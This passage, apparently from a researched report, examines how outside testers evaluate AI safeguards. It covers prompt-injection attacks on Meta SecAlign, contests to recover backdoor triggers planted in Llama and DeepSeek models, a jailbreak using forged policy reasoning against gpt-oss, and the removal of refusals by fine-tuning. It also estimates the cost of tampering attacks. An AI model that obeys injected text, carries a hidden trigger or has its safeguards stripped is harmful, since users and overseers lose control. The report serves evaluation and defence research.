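The released weights also helped explain the failures. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that a gradual, multi-turn attack drew out answers that circuit breakers would normally block. The researchers then compared how Llama models with and without circuit breakers represent such conversations internally, which they could not have done through a chat interface.

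### Meta SecAlign

A user can also be the victim of a malicious prompt. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while working for the user. The danger is greatest for agents, models that can use tools such as email accounts and web browsers.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, to ignore such instructions and released the weights of both. They explained that academic researchers had mostly tested these defences on small models, while companies kept theirs behind closed services. They wanted to speed up research on both attacks and defences, and licensed the models for commercial use as well.

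The models receive untrusted text in a separate, labelled part of the input. For each training example, the developers take an instruction with some accompanying text and insert an unrelated instruction into that text. The good answer *g* follows the real instruction, and the bad answer *b* follows the inserted one. The loss is

*L* = −ln σ(*β* × (ln(*P*(*g*)/*P*₀(*g*)) − ln(*P*(*b*)/*P*₀(*b*))))

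where *P* and *P*₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give an answer, *β* is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). Before training, the two models are the same and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22.

An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the training input, so the model learned to ignore whatever came last, even the user's real request. On the agent benchmark AgentDojo, SecAlign cut the larger model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 59.8% to 6.2%. The new method varies the position and trains on the model's own answers, and the resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks. Injections from a fixed list succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% on the undefended model.

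Chen and colleagues also ran a gradient search against their models. The search succeeded 47.1% of the time on the larger model and 20.7% on the smaller one. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they state that the models remain vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and they cite the outsiders who showed this.

### What outsiders found in Meta SecAlign

Nasr and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite the injected text and kept the versions that worked best. This raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 2% with the fixed list to 96%. *PISmith* (March 2026) reported similar results for an attacker model trained on only 100 examples. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the attacker succeeded against the smaller Meta SecAlign model in 87% of cases at the first attempt and in all of them within ten. Simpler search methods succeeded in 11% to 21% of cases at the first attempt, so a developer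 who tested only with those would have thought the defence fairly sound.

AI agents have also designed attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes search algorithms that agents developed on unrelated models. The best one reached a 100% attack success rate on the larger Meta SecAlign model, compared with 82% for the strongest existing algorithm after careful tuning.

White-box searches are a more realistic threat for prompt injection than for jailbreaks of a hosted model. If a company builds an agent on the released weights, an attacker can download the same weights, find a string of text that works, and put it on a web page for the company's agent to read. A text attack found this way is therefore direct evidence against a claim that an openly released model resists prompt injection. An embedding attack is only a warning, because the attacker can't alter embeddings or activations in the company's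 copy.

The defence has done better in some tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), six adaptive attacks that did not use the weights succeeded only 5% of the time on average against a Llama model with Meta SecAlign, but they were weak attacks, succeeding only about 14% of the time against the undefended model. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that basic injections succeeded 5% of the time against the larger Meta SecAlign model and 16% of the time against the undefended one. In the same paper, repeating the user's task after the untrusted text cut the undefended model's rate from 46% to 10%, so a low rate may be due as much to the layout of the prompt as to the defence.

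The results also depend on the kind of text the model is reading. *LocalAlign* (2026) found that even attacks that used no search succeeded 45% of the time when a Llama model with Meta SecAlign answered questions from Qasper, a dataset unlike its training data. On some other datasets the rate was close to zero. A likely reason, given in *Learning to Inject* (2026), is that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns a boundary with gaps that a trained attacker can find.

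The next step is to run the attacker during training, as TAR does for fine-tuning. Chen and several new colleagues did this in *SecPO*, published in October 2026. One of the new colleagues, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used on Meta SecAlign. *SecPO* reports that the average success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 92.6% to 9.2%, with no loss of usefulness. Those are the developers' own figures, and Meta SecAlign's looked just as good before outsiders attacked it.

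## Running an open challenge on released models

A developer can publish everything a critic needs and still get few or no attacks, as the small number of outside tests of Deep Ignorance suggests. An open challenge is a contest in which organisers set a task, score the entries and usually offer a prize. It draws people to a model at the same time, and readers can compare the results because entrants share a deadline and a scoring method. It also gives entrants a reason to submit failed attempts, which they would rarely write up otherwise. After a 2024 contest, the organisers listed the attempts of all twelve teams, including one that scored slightly worse than no attack.

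### Hunting for planted triggers

That contest took place at SaTML 2024, a conference on machine-learning security. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers, from ETH Zurich, trained five copies of Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests. They also poisoned a quarter of the training data so that each model stopped refusing whenever a request ended with its secret trigger string. Entrants received the weights and had to find, for each model, a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers as harmful as possible. A separate model rated each answer for safety, and a team's score was the sum of its average ratings on the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful answers.

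The five models' scores totalled 12.0 with no trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best three of the twelve valid entries reached −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4, and won $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000. One entrant recovered one model's trigger exactly. For the same model, the winning team found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers.

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder version in February 2026. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that entrants got the full weights of three altered DeepSeek-V3 models, a service for sending prompts and reading activations, and a small model to practise on. Each main model has 671 billion weights, far too many to run on an ordinary computer. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard, gives the firm's published results. About 15 people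 solved the practice model and three solved the first main model, but nobody fully solved the other two.

### Contests to build unlearning methods

In two other large contests, the entrants built the defences. The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning challenge ran on the competition site Kaggle from 11 September to 30 November and drew 1,121 teams. Entrants were given a model that guesses people's ages from photographs and had to make it forget some of the people it had trained on (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*). The organisers, from Google and several universities and research groups, tested each method by comparing 512 models treated with it against 512 models retrained without those people.

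For each photograph, they looked for the simple test that best told the two groups apart. If *a* and *b* are the shares of each group that the test puts in the wrong one, the estimated difference between the groups is

*ε* = max(ln((1 − *δ* − *a*)/*b*), ln((1 − *δ* − *b*)/*a*))

where *δ* is a small constant. Ignoring *δ*, a test that is wrong 20% of the time for both groups gives *ε* = ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that is wrong 40% of the time gives about 0.41. Points halve with each further 0.5 of *ε*, so a method earns four times as many points for the second photograph as for the first. The organisers then averaged the points and reduced the total if the model had become less accurate than the retrained ones.

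Several leading entries beat the existing methods, but Triantafillou and colleagues caution that the entrants had developed their methods by repeatedly improving this score. On a second set of images, with little or no retuning, only some of the leading entries still beat the existing methods.

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), one of a set of shared tasks in language processing, challenged 24 teams to make language models forget half of the documents they had memorised and keep the rest. The documents were invented stories, invented people's personal details and real Wikipedia biographies, and the task used two open OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, fine-tuned to memorise them. Retraining hundreds of models for comparison would have taken too much computation, so the task used measures that needed less. The final score averaged three numbers, shown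 here for three teams' results on the larger model.

| Team | Forgetting and keeping | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| SHA256 | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

The membership score is based on a test for distinguishing biographies the model was meant to forget from ones it never saw. The score equals 1 − 2|*A* − 0.5|, where *A* is 0.5 if the test does no better than chance. ZJUKLAB's low score means the test separated the two kinds almost perfectly, either because the model still remembered the biographies it was meant to forget or because it had become unnaturally bad at predicting them.

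SHA256 had the highest final score, but the organisers disqualified its entry because the model's general knowledge had collapsed. AILS-NTUA won, although its model reportedly wrote gibberish in response to certain prompts. None of the three measures involved retraining, so the contest did not test whether the winning method would resist relearning. The runners-up argue in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that membership scores and word-overlap measures are not enough to show that unlearning has succeeded.

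### OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models that it had already tested, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The same day, it opened a Kaggle contest to find new vulnerabilities in the smaller model, which Infosecurity Magazine says can run on most laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory. Turkmenportal, a news site, reported that teams had 21 days and that a panel from OpenAI and other laboratories would divide $500,000 equally among ten winners. More than 5,900 people took part and over 600 entries were ranked, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a Munich research centre whose members placed in the top 20.

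Entrants could submit up to five flaws of any kind, so their findings had no common measure. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, ndurner highlights an entry that got around the model's rules by adding forged reasoning about an invented policy to the prompt. Other developers can learn from the findings what to look for, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need.

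Contests on hosted models can have large prize pools too. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, held one with the UK AI Security Institute that offered $171,800 in prizes. Entrants can attack commercial models whose weights haven't been released, but only by sending them text, so these contests can't test claims about unlearning or tamper resistance.

### Planting an answer or leaving the task open

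Organisers who plant the answer can mark entries quickly and measure how much the entrants missed. Jane Street knows that entrants failed to find two of its three main triggers, whereas OpenAI can't know how many flaws in gpt-oss-20b remain undiscovered.

Entrants can find planted triggers through shortcuts that work only because of how the organisers built the challenge. At SaTML, the top two teams compared the five models' token embeddings and looked for unusual changes, which arose because training had used the trigger's tokens so often. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real investigator is unlikely to have several models that differ only in their triggers. Organisers can spot this problem by checking whether the winning method works on a single model, and can reduce it by not releasing near-copies.

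An answer key can also be too narrow or too broad. Jane Street's practice model should have reacted to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often reacted to any mention of pi. tushard found that a few harmless opening phrases repeatedly led the first main model to write a less secure login check. This wasn't the planted trigger, so it earned nothing, though a company about to use the model might care about it more. Entrants can also be confidently wrong. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed in March to have solved all three main models, but the firm's later announcement contradicts this.

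A sponsor might also be tempted to change the answer after seeing the entries. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a contest that ended in July 2026. Before it started, the organisers published a cryptographic commitment to their answer and file hashes for all seven models, so that anyone could later check that neither the answer nor the models had changed. One model had a hidden trigger, five were decoys and one was a demonstration.

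Planting could also work for unlearning and data filtering. The organisers could train a model on one set of invented facts, make it unlearn them, and leave a similar set out of training. Entrants would try to recover both sets. If they recovered more of the unlearned facts, that would suggest unlearning had suppressed those facts rather than removed them.

### Hiding the scoring set

Entrants who can see the scoring questions can tune their attacks to those questions. SaTML's organisers released 42,000 training examples and 500 for validation but kept 2,300 private for the final scores, so a string that worked only on the public examples would have done badly.

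Hiding the set is harder when entrants need it to do the task. An unlearning method has to be given the documents to forget, and Ramakrishna and colleagues realised that a team with the documents could retrain the original model on the ones to keep. They therefore asked for code and ran it themselves on private documents. This prevented such retraining, but many entrants had no computer like the organisers' and sent untested code. The organisers had to modify nearly all of it by hand. One team did poorly on the larger model because of a bug, then came third on the smaller one after fixing it.

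A hidden set doesn't stop entrants from exploiting a known scoring rule. The SemEval organisers excluded any version of the larger model that scored below 0.371 on MMLU, three quarters of its original score. Most entries stayed above the limit, and the organisers suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning just short of it. Without the limit, team SHA256's damaged model would have won, because its high marks for forgetting outweighed the loss of nearly half its MMLU score. When a ranking differs from what a sensible user would prefer, that suggests the scoring rule is at fault.

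### Deciding what counts as a break

If the definition of a break is loose, entrants will submit things that aren't breaks. SaTML's rules banned strings that contained instructions and strings that made the model give the same harmful reply to everything, because an entrant could have scored well with these without finding anything like a trigger. In a contest on hosted models, Gray Swan counted only one break per person for each behaviour on each model, so nobody could climb the rankings by submitting small variations of one prompt.

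A strict definition can exclude the attacks that matter most. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that OpenAI asked for "novel" vulnerabilities. That requirement suits a search for new ideas, but an old attack that works every time may win nothing, and readers of the winning entries could miss the easiest way to break the model.

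Expert judges can handle flaws that no rule anticipated, but they can miss errors in a long technical report. After the gpt-oss contest, ndurner corrected a chart in his entry, where a wrongly specified baseline had reversed the direction of an effect. He had presented at the closing workshop alongside the other prize-winners and honourable mentions, so the judges had apparently missed the mistake. Organisers can catch more such errors by rerunning each leading entry before announcing the results.

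Organizers also need to specify which parts of a system are being tested. In a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, people attacked an open OLMo model protected by a second, guard model, according to a winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A successful attack could have exploited a weakness in either model or in how they worked together. A contest meant to find out what a model's weights contain should therefore test that model on its own.

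When a challenge tests a claim about tamper resistance, the organisers can take the attack budget, the failure threshold and the minimum usability of the attacked model from that claim. They could use the attacks in *TamperBench* as the baseline to beat, which would discourage people from resubmitting known methods.

### Paying for the first break or the cheapest

A prize for the first break gets quick results, but once someone wins it, the others have less reason to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the hosted model to answer all five biology questions, with smaller awards possible for partial success. A winning entry would prove that such a prompt exists but wouldn't show how long it took to find. Gray Swan set aside $5,000 for first breaks and $15,000 for the people who broke the most behaviours, which gave latecomers a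 reason to compete.

Paying for the break that uses the fewest resources is better suited to a claim with an attack budget, because each improvement lowers the known resources an attack needs. But it gives entrants a reason to leave out the resources they used to find the attack. Someone might try 200 combinations of settings and submit the one run that succeeded in 50 steps. The organisers can detect this by repeating the run with new random seeds, because it will usually fail. They can also ask for a log of every attempt and rank entries by their worst result over several reruns.

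The prize in the July 2026 trigger challenge doubled every morning until the organisers revealed the answer, according to ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*. If the final amount was $51,200, the prize was worth only $400 a week earlier. The day someone claims such a prize could in theory suggest what the work was worth to them, but a person who solves the puzzle early may gamble on waiting for a larger prize, so a late claim doesn't prove that the trigger was hard to find.

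Even a large prize amounts to little per entry when many people compete for it. OpenAI's $500,000 comes to about $830 for each of 600 entries, and SaTML's $7,000 to about $580 for each of twelve. At the $125 an hour that Schneier considered a conservative rate for experts, neither amount per entry covers a full day's work. Organisers can tell that a prize is too small if the entries mostly reuse standard tools or come from people still learning the field.

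Funding entrants' computing may help more than offering a larger prize. SaTML's organisers granted computing time to all five applicants, mostly undergraduates, and two of the three winning teams depended on it. Rando and colleagues still doubted that such contests advance research enough to justify the organisers' work. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest on an image model that offered successful entrants co-authorship of the final report and a share of $1,000 for each planted flaw. Two of the five successful entries found all four flaws.

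### Disclosure and duration

If entrants publish attacks during a contest, others can copy them, and the final ranking no longer reflects independent work. *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a listing for entrants in the gpt-oss contest, asked them to keep findings private until the deadline. A longer delay makes sense for a hosted model because the company can repair it in the meantime, but it does little for a released one.

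Keeping the entries secret permanently would defeat the purpose of the contest, because outsiders couldn't check the ranking or the sponsor's description of the entries. SaTML's organisers published every string that entrants submitted, together with the models and data. This was safe because Llama-2 7B can provide little information about committing crimes that isn't easy to find online. For a more capable model, organisers can limit the contest to proxy knowledge so that they can also publish the winning attacks.

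A short contest favours people who already have suitable tools. Three weeks is enough to run known attacks on a new model, but studying an unfamiliar defence and designing an attack for it may take months. If nearly all the entries adapt existing methods, the contest was probably too short. A long contest can lose entrants' attention, and they may not use the extra time to improve their attacks. SaTML's organisers offered to score early attempts a month before the deadline but received only three. Two were invalid, and none came from the eventual winners.

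Organisers can combine a short contest with a longer test by leaving the models and scoring code online after the deadline. They can also keep part of the hidden set unpublished and use it to score later attacks at fixed dates. Someone with an idea a year later can then get a result comparable with the original entrants' results.

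## What a break or a survival shows

One valid break disproves a claim that no attack within a given budget succeeds. If a contest or a series of outside tests ends without a reported break, readers learn only that the people who tried failed with the attacks they used.

Rosati and colleagues define resistance in a way that makes the difference exact. Let *s*(*a*) be the number of training steps that attack *a* needs to bring the model's error on the forbidden subject down to a chosen level. The model's resistance to a family of attacks *A* is

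*R* = the smallest *s*(*a*) for any *a* in *A*.

Testers can run only some of the attacks in *A*, so the smallest number of steps they find is at least *R*. If the best of 30 attacks takes 4,000 steps, *R* is at most 4,000, but an untried attack might take 40. Testing can lower the upper limit on *R*, but it can't establish a lower limit, however many attacks fail.

Rosati and colleagues rescaled the Deep Ignorance models and found that this changed how many steps the same attack took. Before rescaling, the filtered model needed a median of 150 steps to get 60% of the attacker's training questions right, and the unfiltered model needed 125. Rescaling lowered the filtered model's figure to 125, and rescaling the unfiltered model the other way raised its figure to 225. All these figures are multiples of 25, apparently the interval between measurements, so the drop from 150 to 125 is small.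 But the larger change shows that a model can resist a fixed attack for longer for reasons unrelated to the knowledge it contains.

### Checking an alleged break

Before accepting a reported break, a reader should check that:

- the tester attacked the checkpoint that the claim covers
- the attack stayed within the stated budget
- the attacked model is still usable
- the attack recovered the knowledge and did not newly teach it, if the developer claimed that the knowledge was absent
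- the higher score reflects knowledge and not a trick for taking the test.

For a released model, a matching file hash confirms that the tester used the same weights the developer released. If the tester had to rebuild anything, it helps to have the developer agree that the rebuilt version is correct. Qi and colleagues re-implemented RepNoise and TAR, and contacted the teams behind both methods to confirm that the re-implementations were correct.

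Developers often leave part of the attacker's budget unstated. RepNoise's threat model covered only fine-tuning, so an attack that deletes weights would not refute the claim. It set no limit on the learning rate, though the developers had tested only a narrow range. Qi and colleagues kept mostly to conditions that the developers claimed their defenses could withstand, which made their results harder to dismiss. A limit on training steps also leaves out preparation, such as rescaling the weights beforehand, which a budget in computation or money would include.

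The harm score and the usability score have to come from the same attacked copy of the model. A tester who reports the highest biology score from one run and fluent text from another hasn't shown that any single copy can both score that high and write fluently.

An attack can teach a model something new, and whether that matters depends on the claim being tested. A claim that a model resists retraining fails if the retrained model answers the questions, even if the training text supplied every answer. But a claim that the developer removed the knowledge fails only if the knowledge returns without the attacker supplying it, as it did when Qi and colleagues retrained the RepNoise model on harmless answers.

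Test-taking tricks alone can raise the score considerably. On the 405 WMDP biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 73% and their strongly filtered one 49%. An attack that brought the filtered model up to 73% on these questions, and changed nothing else, would raise its overall score by nearly 8 points. An attack that recovered the filtered knowledge should also raise the score on the other 868 questions.

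Setting the failure threshold before the attack prevents some arguments, though a result can still be too close to the threshold to be clear. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defence that makes a model give flawed answers once an attacker has removed its safety training. The criteria for a breach, registered in advance, included a limit of 20% on the share of fully usable answers. In one attack, which assembled answers from many samples, that share reached 13.6%. The defence passed, but the margin of error included 20%, so it was not a clear survival.

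### How far failed attacks should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 0.3 chance of being true before anyone outside tests it. Suppose also that a competent team finds a break in a false claim half the time and never finds a valid one in a true claim. If *n* independent teams try and fail, the chance that the claim is true becomes

*P* = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ).

After one failure this is 0.3/0.65, or 0.46. After three it is 0.3/0.3875, or 0.77.

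Now suppose the developer releases the model and nobody publishes anything. If there is a one-in-five chance that a single team tried, a false claim would go unbroken with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The reader's estimate rises only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or 0.32. If the reader learns that a team tried and failed, the estimate rises to 0.46. Researchers who don't publish a failed attack therefore withhold most of the evidence it could have given readers.

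Selective publication can be worse. A developer could hire three teams and publish one report of a failure to break the claim, without mentioning the other two teams. If the claim is false, the probability that at least one team fails to break it is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the developer can usually produce such a report. A reader who knew this would raise the estimate only to 0.33. Registering every test before it begins would prevent this selective reporting.

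Teams that share tools and ideas also provide less evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all false claims have an obvious flaw, which each team finds 90% of the time, and the other half have an obscure one, which each team finds 10% of the time. A single team finds a break in half of all false claims. But if one team fails, any flaw is probably obscure, and the next team will probably miss it too. Three failures then raise the estimated probability that the claim is true to 0.54 instead of 0.77, and ten raise it to only 0.71. A team that tries a new kind of attack provides more evidence than several that run the same suite.

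The estimate depends heavily on the assumed success rate of one half. One failed attack raises it to 0.32 if the team finds only 10% of breaks, and to 0.81 if the team finds 90%. Testers can roughly estimate their own rate by running the same attack on a model known to be breakable, such as one treated with RMU. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the new safeguard is very weak evidence that the safeguard works.

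Mistaken reports of breaks also affect the calculation. If testers wrongly report a break for 5% of true claims, a claim still has a 0.04 chance of being true after an unchecked report. If they wrongly report one for 30%, the chance is 0.20, which is high enough to justify rerunning the attack before dismissing the safeguard.

### What an attack costs

A number of steps says little about what an attacker can afford, so it helps to convert the budget into computation. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the gradient takes about four more. Training a model with *P* weights on *D* tokens therefore takes about

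*C* = 6 × *P* × *D* operations.

The Deep Ignorance models each have 6.86 billion weights. By this formula, training one on 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and the largest attack, on 305 million tokens, took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹, or about 0.06% as many. O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure for training, 3.14 × 10²², mainly because their program recalculated some intermediate results to save memory. If the attack also did this, the percentage stays the same.

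The attack was slightly larger relative to training when measured in processor time. Training took about 15,632 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, while the attack took 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 processor-hours, about 0.2% as much. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor-hour, training would cost $47,000 and the attack about $100. The first 100 of the attack's 10,000 steps would cost about a dollar. The same attack on a model with 405 billion weights would cost roughly $6,000 if it ran equally efficiently.

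Some safeguards fail far below this level. Łucki and colleagues needed only about 30 training steps to recover most of what RMU had suppressed. At 1,000 tokens a step, that is roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, one ten-thousandth of what the filtered models withstood.

### Computation, text and expertise

At these prices, almost anyone can afford the computation. Attackers also need less and less skill in machine learning, since they can use standard training programs. The toolkit from Dombrowski and colleagues even searches for good fine-tuning settings automatically.

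The best argument for filtering as a barrier is O'Brien and colleagues' claim that attackers need good text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support from short attacks on models that had unlearned invented facts. The strongest attack trained the model on the forgotten examples and material it was meant to keep. Training on indirect substitutes recovered far less, though a longer attack might have narrowed the difference.

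But an attacker could find any text that a filter removes from a public web collection. The papers used in the attacks in Deep Ignorance came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. WMDP's $200,000 cost also covered its test questions, so the papers alone cost less. Most of the work is choosing the right documents, and language models can do part of it. O'Brien and colleagues used one to judge about 75,000 web documents for their filter. They acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent collecting dangerous text affects an attack's success.

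The need for expertise in the forbidden subject is probably the larger obstacle. In *Fool's Gold*, training that ignored whether answers were correct often left the defence in place, while training on informative hazardous data could largely undo it. An attacker who can't tell good material from bad may end up with a model that is confidently wrong. Experts who can choose the right material have less need of the model, but they could retrain it once and give copies to people without that expertise, after which the difficulty of retraining would no longer protect anyone.

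An attacker can also use another model, so the effort needed to obtain the capability is whichever is less: the effort to break this safeguard or the effort to get the same knowledge elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B does far better on the biology questions than even the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model, and its refusals are easy to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals from Llama models by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Their toolkit can also suppress refusals without training.

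Better unfiltered models are freely available, so people who want help with dangerous biology have little reason to attack a Deep Ignorance model. Its survival is evidence about filtering, but it doesn't make the public safer while those other models are available. The safeguard would matter more on a model that was more capable than any unprotected open model, but only until another developer released an unprotected equivalent. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models lag closed ones by six to twelve months.

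### From a small model to a larger one

Developers usually release a small model to support a claim about a method, and then want to apply the method to a larger model that outsiders can't test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives some of the best evidence on whether filtering scales, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, but the trends are mixed.

Before any attack, filtering worked better on larger models. To match the largest filtered models at predicting medical text, an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth as much computation if the filter had removed whole documents, and less than one seven-thousandth as much if it had removed individual medical tokens.

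Removing the safeguard from larger models took less retraining relative to their original training. The total amount of retraining may still grow with size, so larger filtered models aren't necessarily easier to break. But a developer can't assume that if a model is ten times more expensive to train, its safeguard will be ten times more expensive to remove.

The kind of filter mattered too. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token removal as to undo RMU. Undoing the removal of whole documents, the method used in Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. Those figures come from the easier test of predicting medical papers, but they suggest that the very large advantage of filtering over unlearning that Deep Ignorance reported may not hold for other measures and subjects.

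The largest model in that study was about 30 times the size of the smallest. A model with 405 billion weights would be 225 times the size of that largest model, so applying the trend to it is mostly guesswork. Glarou and Jaggi tested models with up to one billion weights and likewise leave larger models and other subjects to future work.

A reader can include this uncertainty in the earlier calculation. Suppose a safeguard that holds on the small model has a 0.6 chance of holding on the large one, and a safeguard that fails on the small model has a 0.1 chance. After three independent failed attacks on the small model, the chance that the claim about that model was true was 0.77. The chance for the large model is then 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.1, or about 0.49. A valid break of the small model would reduce the large model's chance to 0.1. The 0.6 and 0.1 are guesses, and nobody has enough data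 yet to replace them.

Developers could measure how resistance to retraining changes with model size by releasing several sizes trained in the same way and predicting, before any attack, how much retraining the next size will withstand. A few correct predictions would justify more confidence than one model surviving an attack. The large model would also have to resemble the small ones in other respects. The Deep Ignorance models handle only text and have not had the usual training to act as assistants. A product that can search the web needs its own test, because filtered models could still use dangerous information in their prompts.

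The results of Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that the same successful attack could be harmless on a small model and serious on a large one.

### From proxy knowledge to real hazard

An ideal test would give the model realistic, high-risk requests and compare its answers with experts' answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, so they multiply WMDP accuracy by compliance instead. A model with 70% accuracy scores 0.07 if it complies with 10% of dangerous requests and 0.63 if it complies with 90%.

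This measure can rank versions of a model, but it is a poor estimate of absolute danger. A model with no relevant knowledge that never refuses would score about 0.25, because guessing gets 25% of WMDP questions right. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions, so a high score doesn't show that the model answers the dangerous ones correctly. O'Brien and colleagues note that causing real harm may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools, which WMDP doesn't test.

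Results on a proxy subject can overstate or understate the real danger, so readers can't correct for the proxy by adding or subtracting a few points. A break may overstate the danger because researchers have already collected suitable papers on the proxy subject, whereas an attacker might struggle to assemble hazardous material. If the filter survives, the real danger may still be greater than the result suggests, because dangerous details could appear in documents quite unlike the papers used to build the filter and the test.

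People with authorised access to dangerous questions could check how well the proxy works without publishing them. WMDP did this with 122 private questions, before and after unlearning. It would be more useful to repeat the check on several models after tampering attacks, and report only whether the private and public scores rose together. If the public score recovered while the private one stayed near chance, the attack would have restored the proxy knowledge but not the hazardous knowledge.

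### Results and the conclusions they support

The estimates in the table use the assumptions of the worked example, starting from 0.3.

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One valid break within the budget | The claim about this checkpoint is false. | Whether a repaired version would hold |
| A break that exceeds the budget | The claim stands, and the cost of breaking the safeguard has a known upper limit. | Whether a cheaper attack exists |
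| Knowledge returns after training on unrelated text | The developer suppressed the knowledge without removing it. | How much an attacker could recover with better text |
| Knowledge appears after training on text that contains it | The model is teachable at that cost. | Whether it knew any of it before |
| The score rises only on questions with shortcuts | The model got better at the test. | Whether it knows more of the subject |
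| One competent attack fails, though it works on a model known to be breakable | The claim is somewhat more likely to be true (0.46). | Whether a different kind of attack would work |
| Three independent teams fail | The claim is probably true (0.77). | Flaws that all three would miss |
| Nobody publishes anything | The claim is hardly more likely than before (0.32). | Whether anyone tried |
| A safeguard survives on a small model | The method is worth testing on a larger one. | Whether it holds at the larger size |
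| A safeguard survives on proxy questions | The model resists relearning the proxy subject within the attacks tried. | Whether it lacks knowledge that would help someone cause harm |

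## Why developers withhold the weights

Companies usually withhold the weights of their most capable models, and some of their reasons are much better than others. OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Two weeks later, Anthropic described an experiment in which it had trained models with and without text about weapons of mass destruction, but it did not publish the weights.

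### Anthropic's filtering study

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of finding documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared most of them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a classifier for catching harmful documents without flagging harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96, but running it on all the training data would have cost too much. They instead chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, that scored 0.94.

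They then trained models in pairs on equal numbers of documents, one model with the filter and one without. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They describe this as a reduction of one third because guessing scores 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%.

The filtered model kept about two thirds of the baseline's advantage over guessing. With the weights, a critic could check how much of this advantage came from multiple-choice shortcuts, and how fast each model learns the subject when retrained. Chen, Tucker and colleagues leave resistance to fine-tuning for future work, so nobody has publicly tested it, although it is the property that matters most to an attacker who has the weights.

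The researchers reported a result that counts against their methods. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check, the filter stopped working and the WMDP score rose slightly, although Sonnet had ranked first among the classifiers. They suspect that the documents a language model had written for the ranking were unlike real training text. Outsiders can't investigate this without the filter or the models.

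### A broken safeguard cannot be recalled

In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI gives the most serious reason for withholding weights. Once the weights are public, an attacker can fine-tune the model for harm, and the company can neither add protections nor withdraw access. The argument is strongest if one assumes that attackers will succeed. That assumption is reasonable, since *TamperBench* found a damaging attack on every model it tested. The developer then has to ask how much harm the model could do without its safeguards.

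OpenAI tried to answer that question before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. Even a $1 million budget is about a sixth of that, a far larger share than in the attacks on the Deep Ignorance models.

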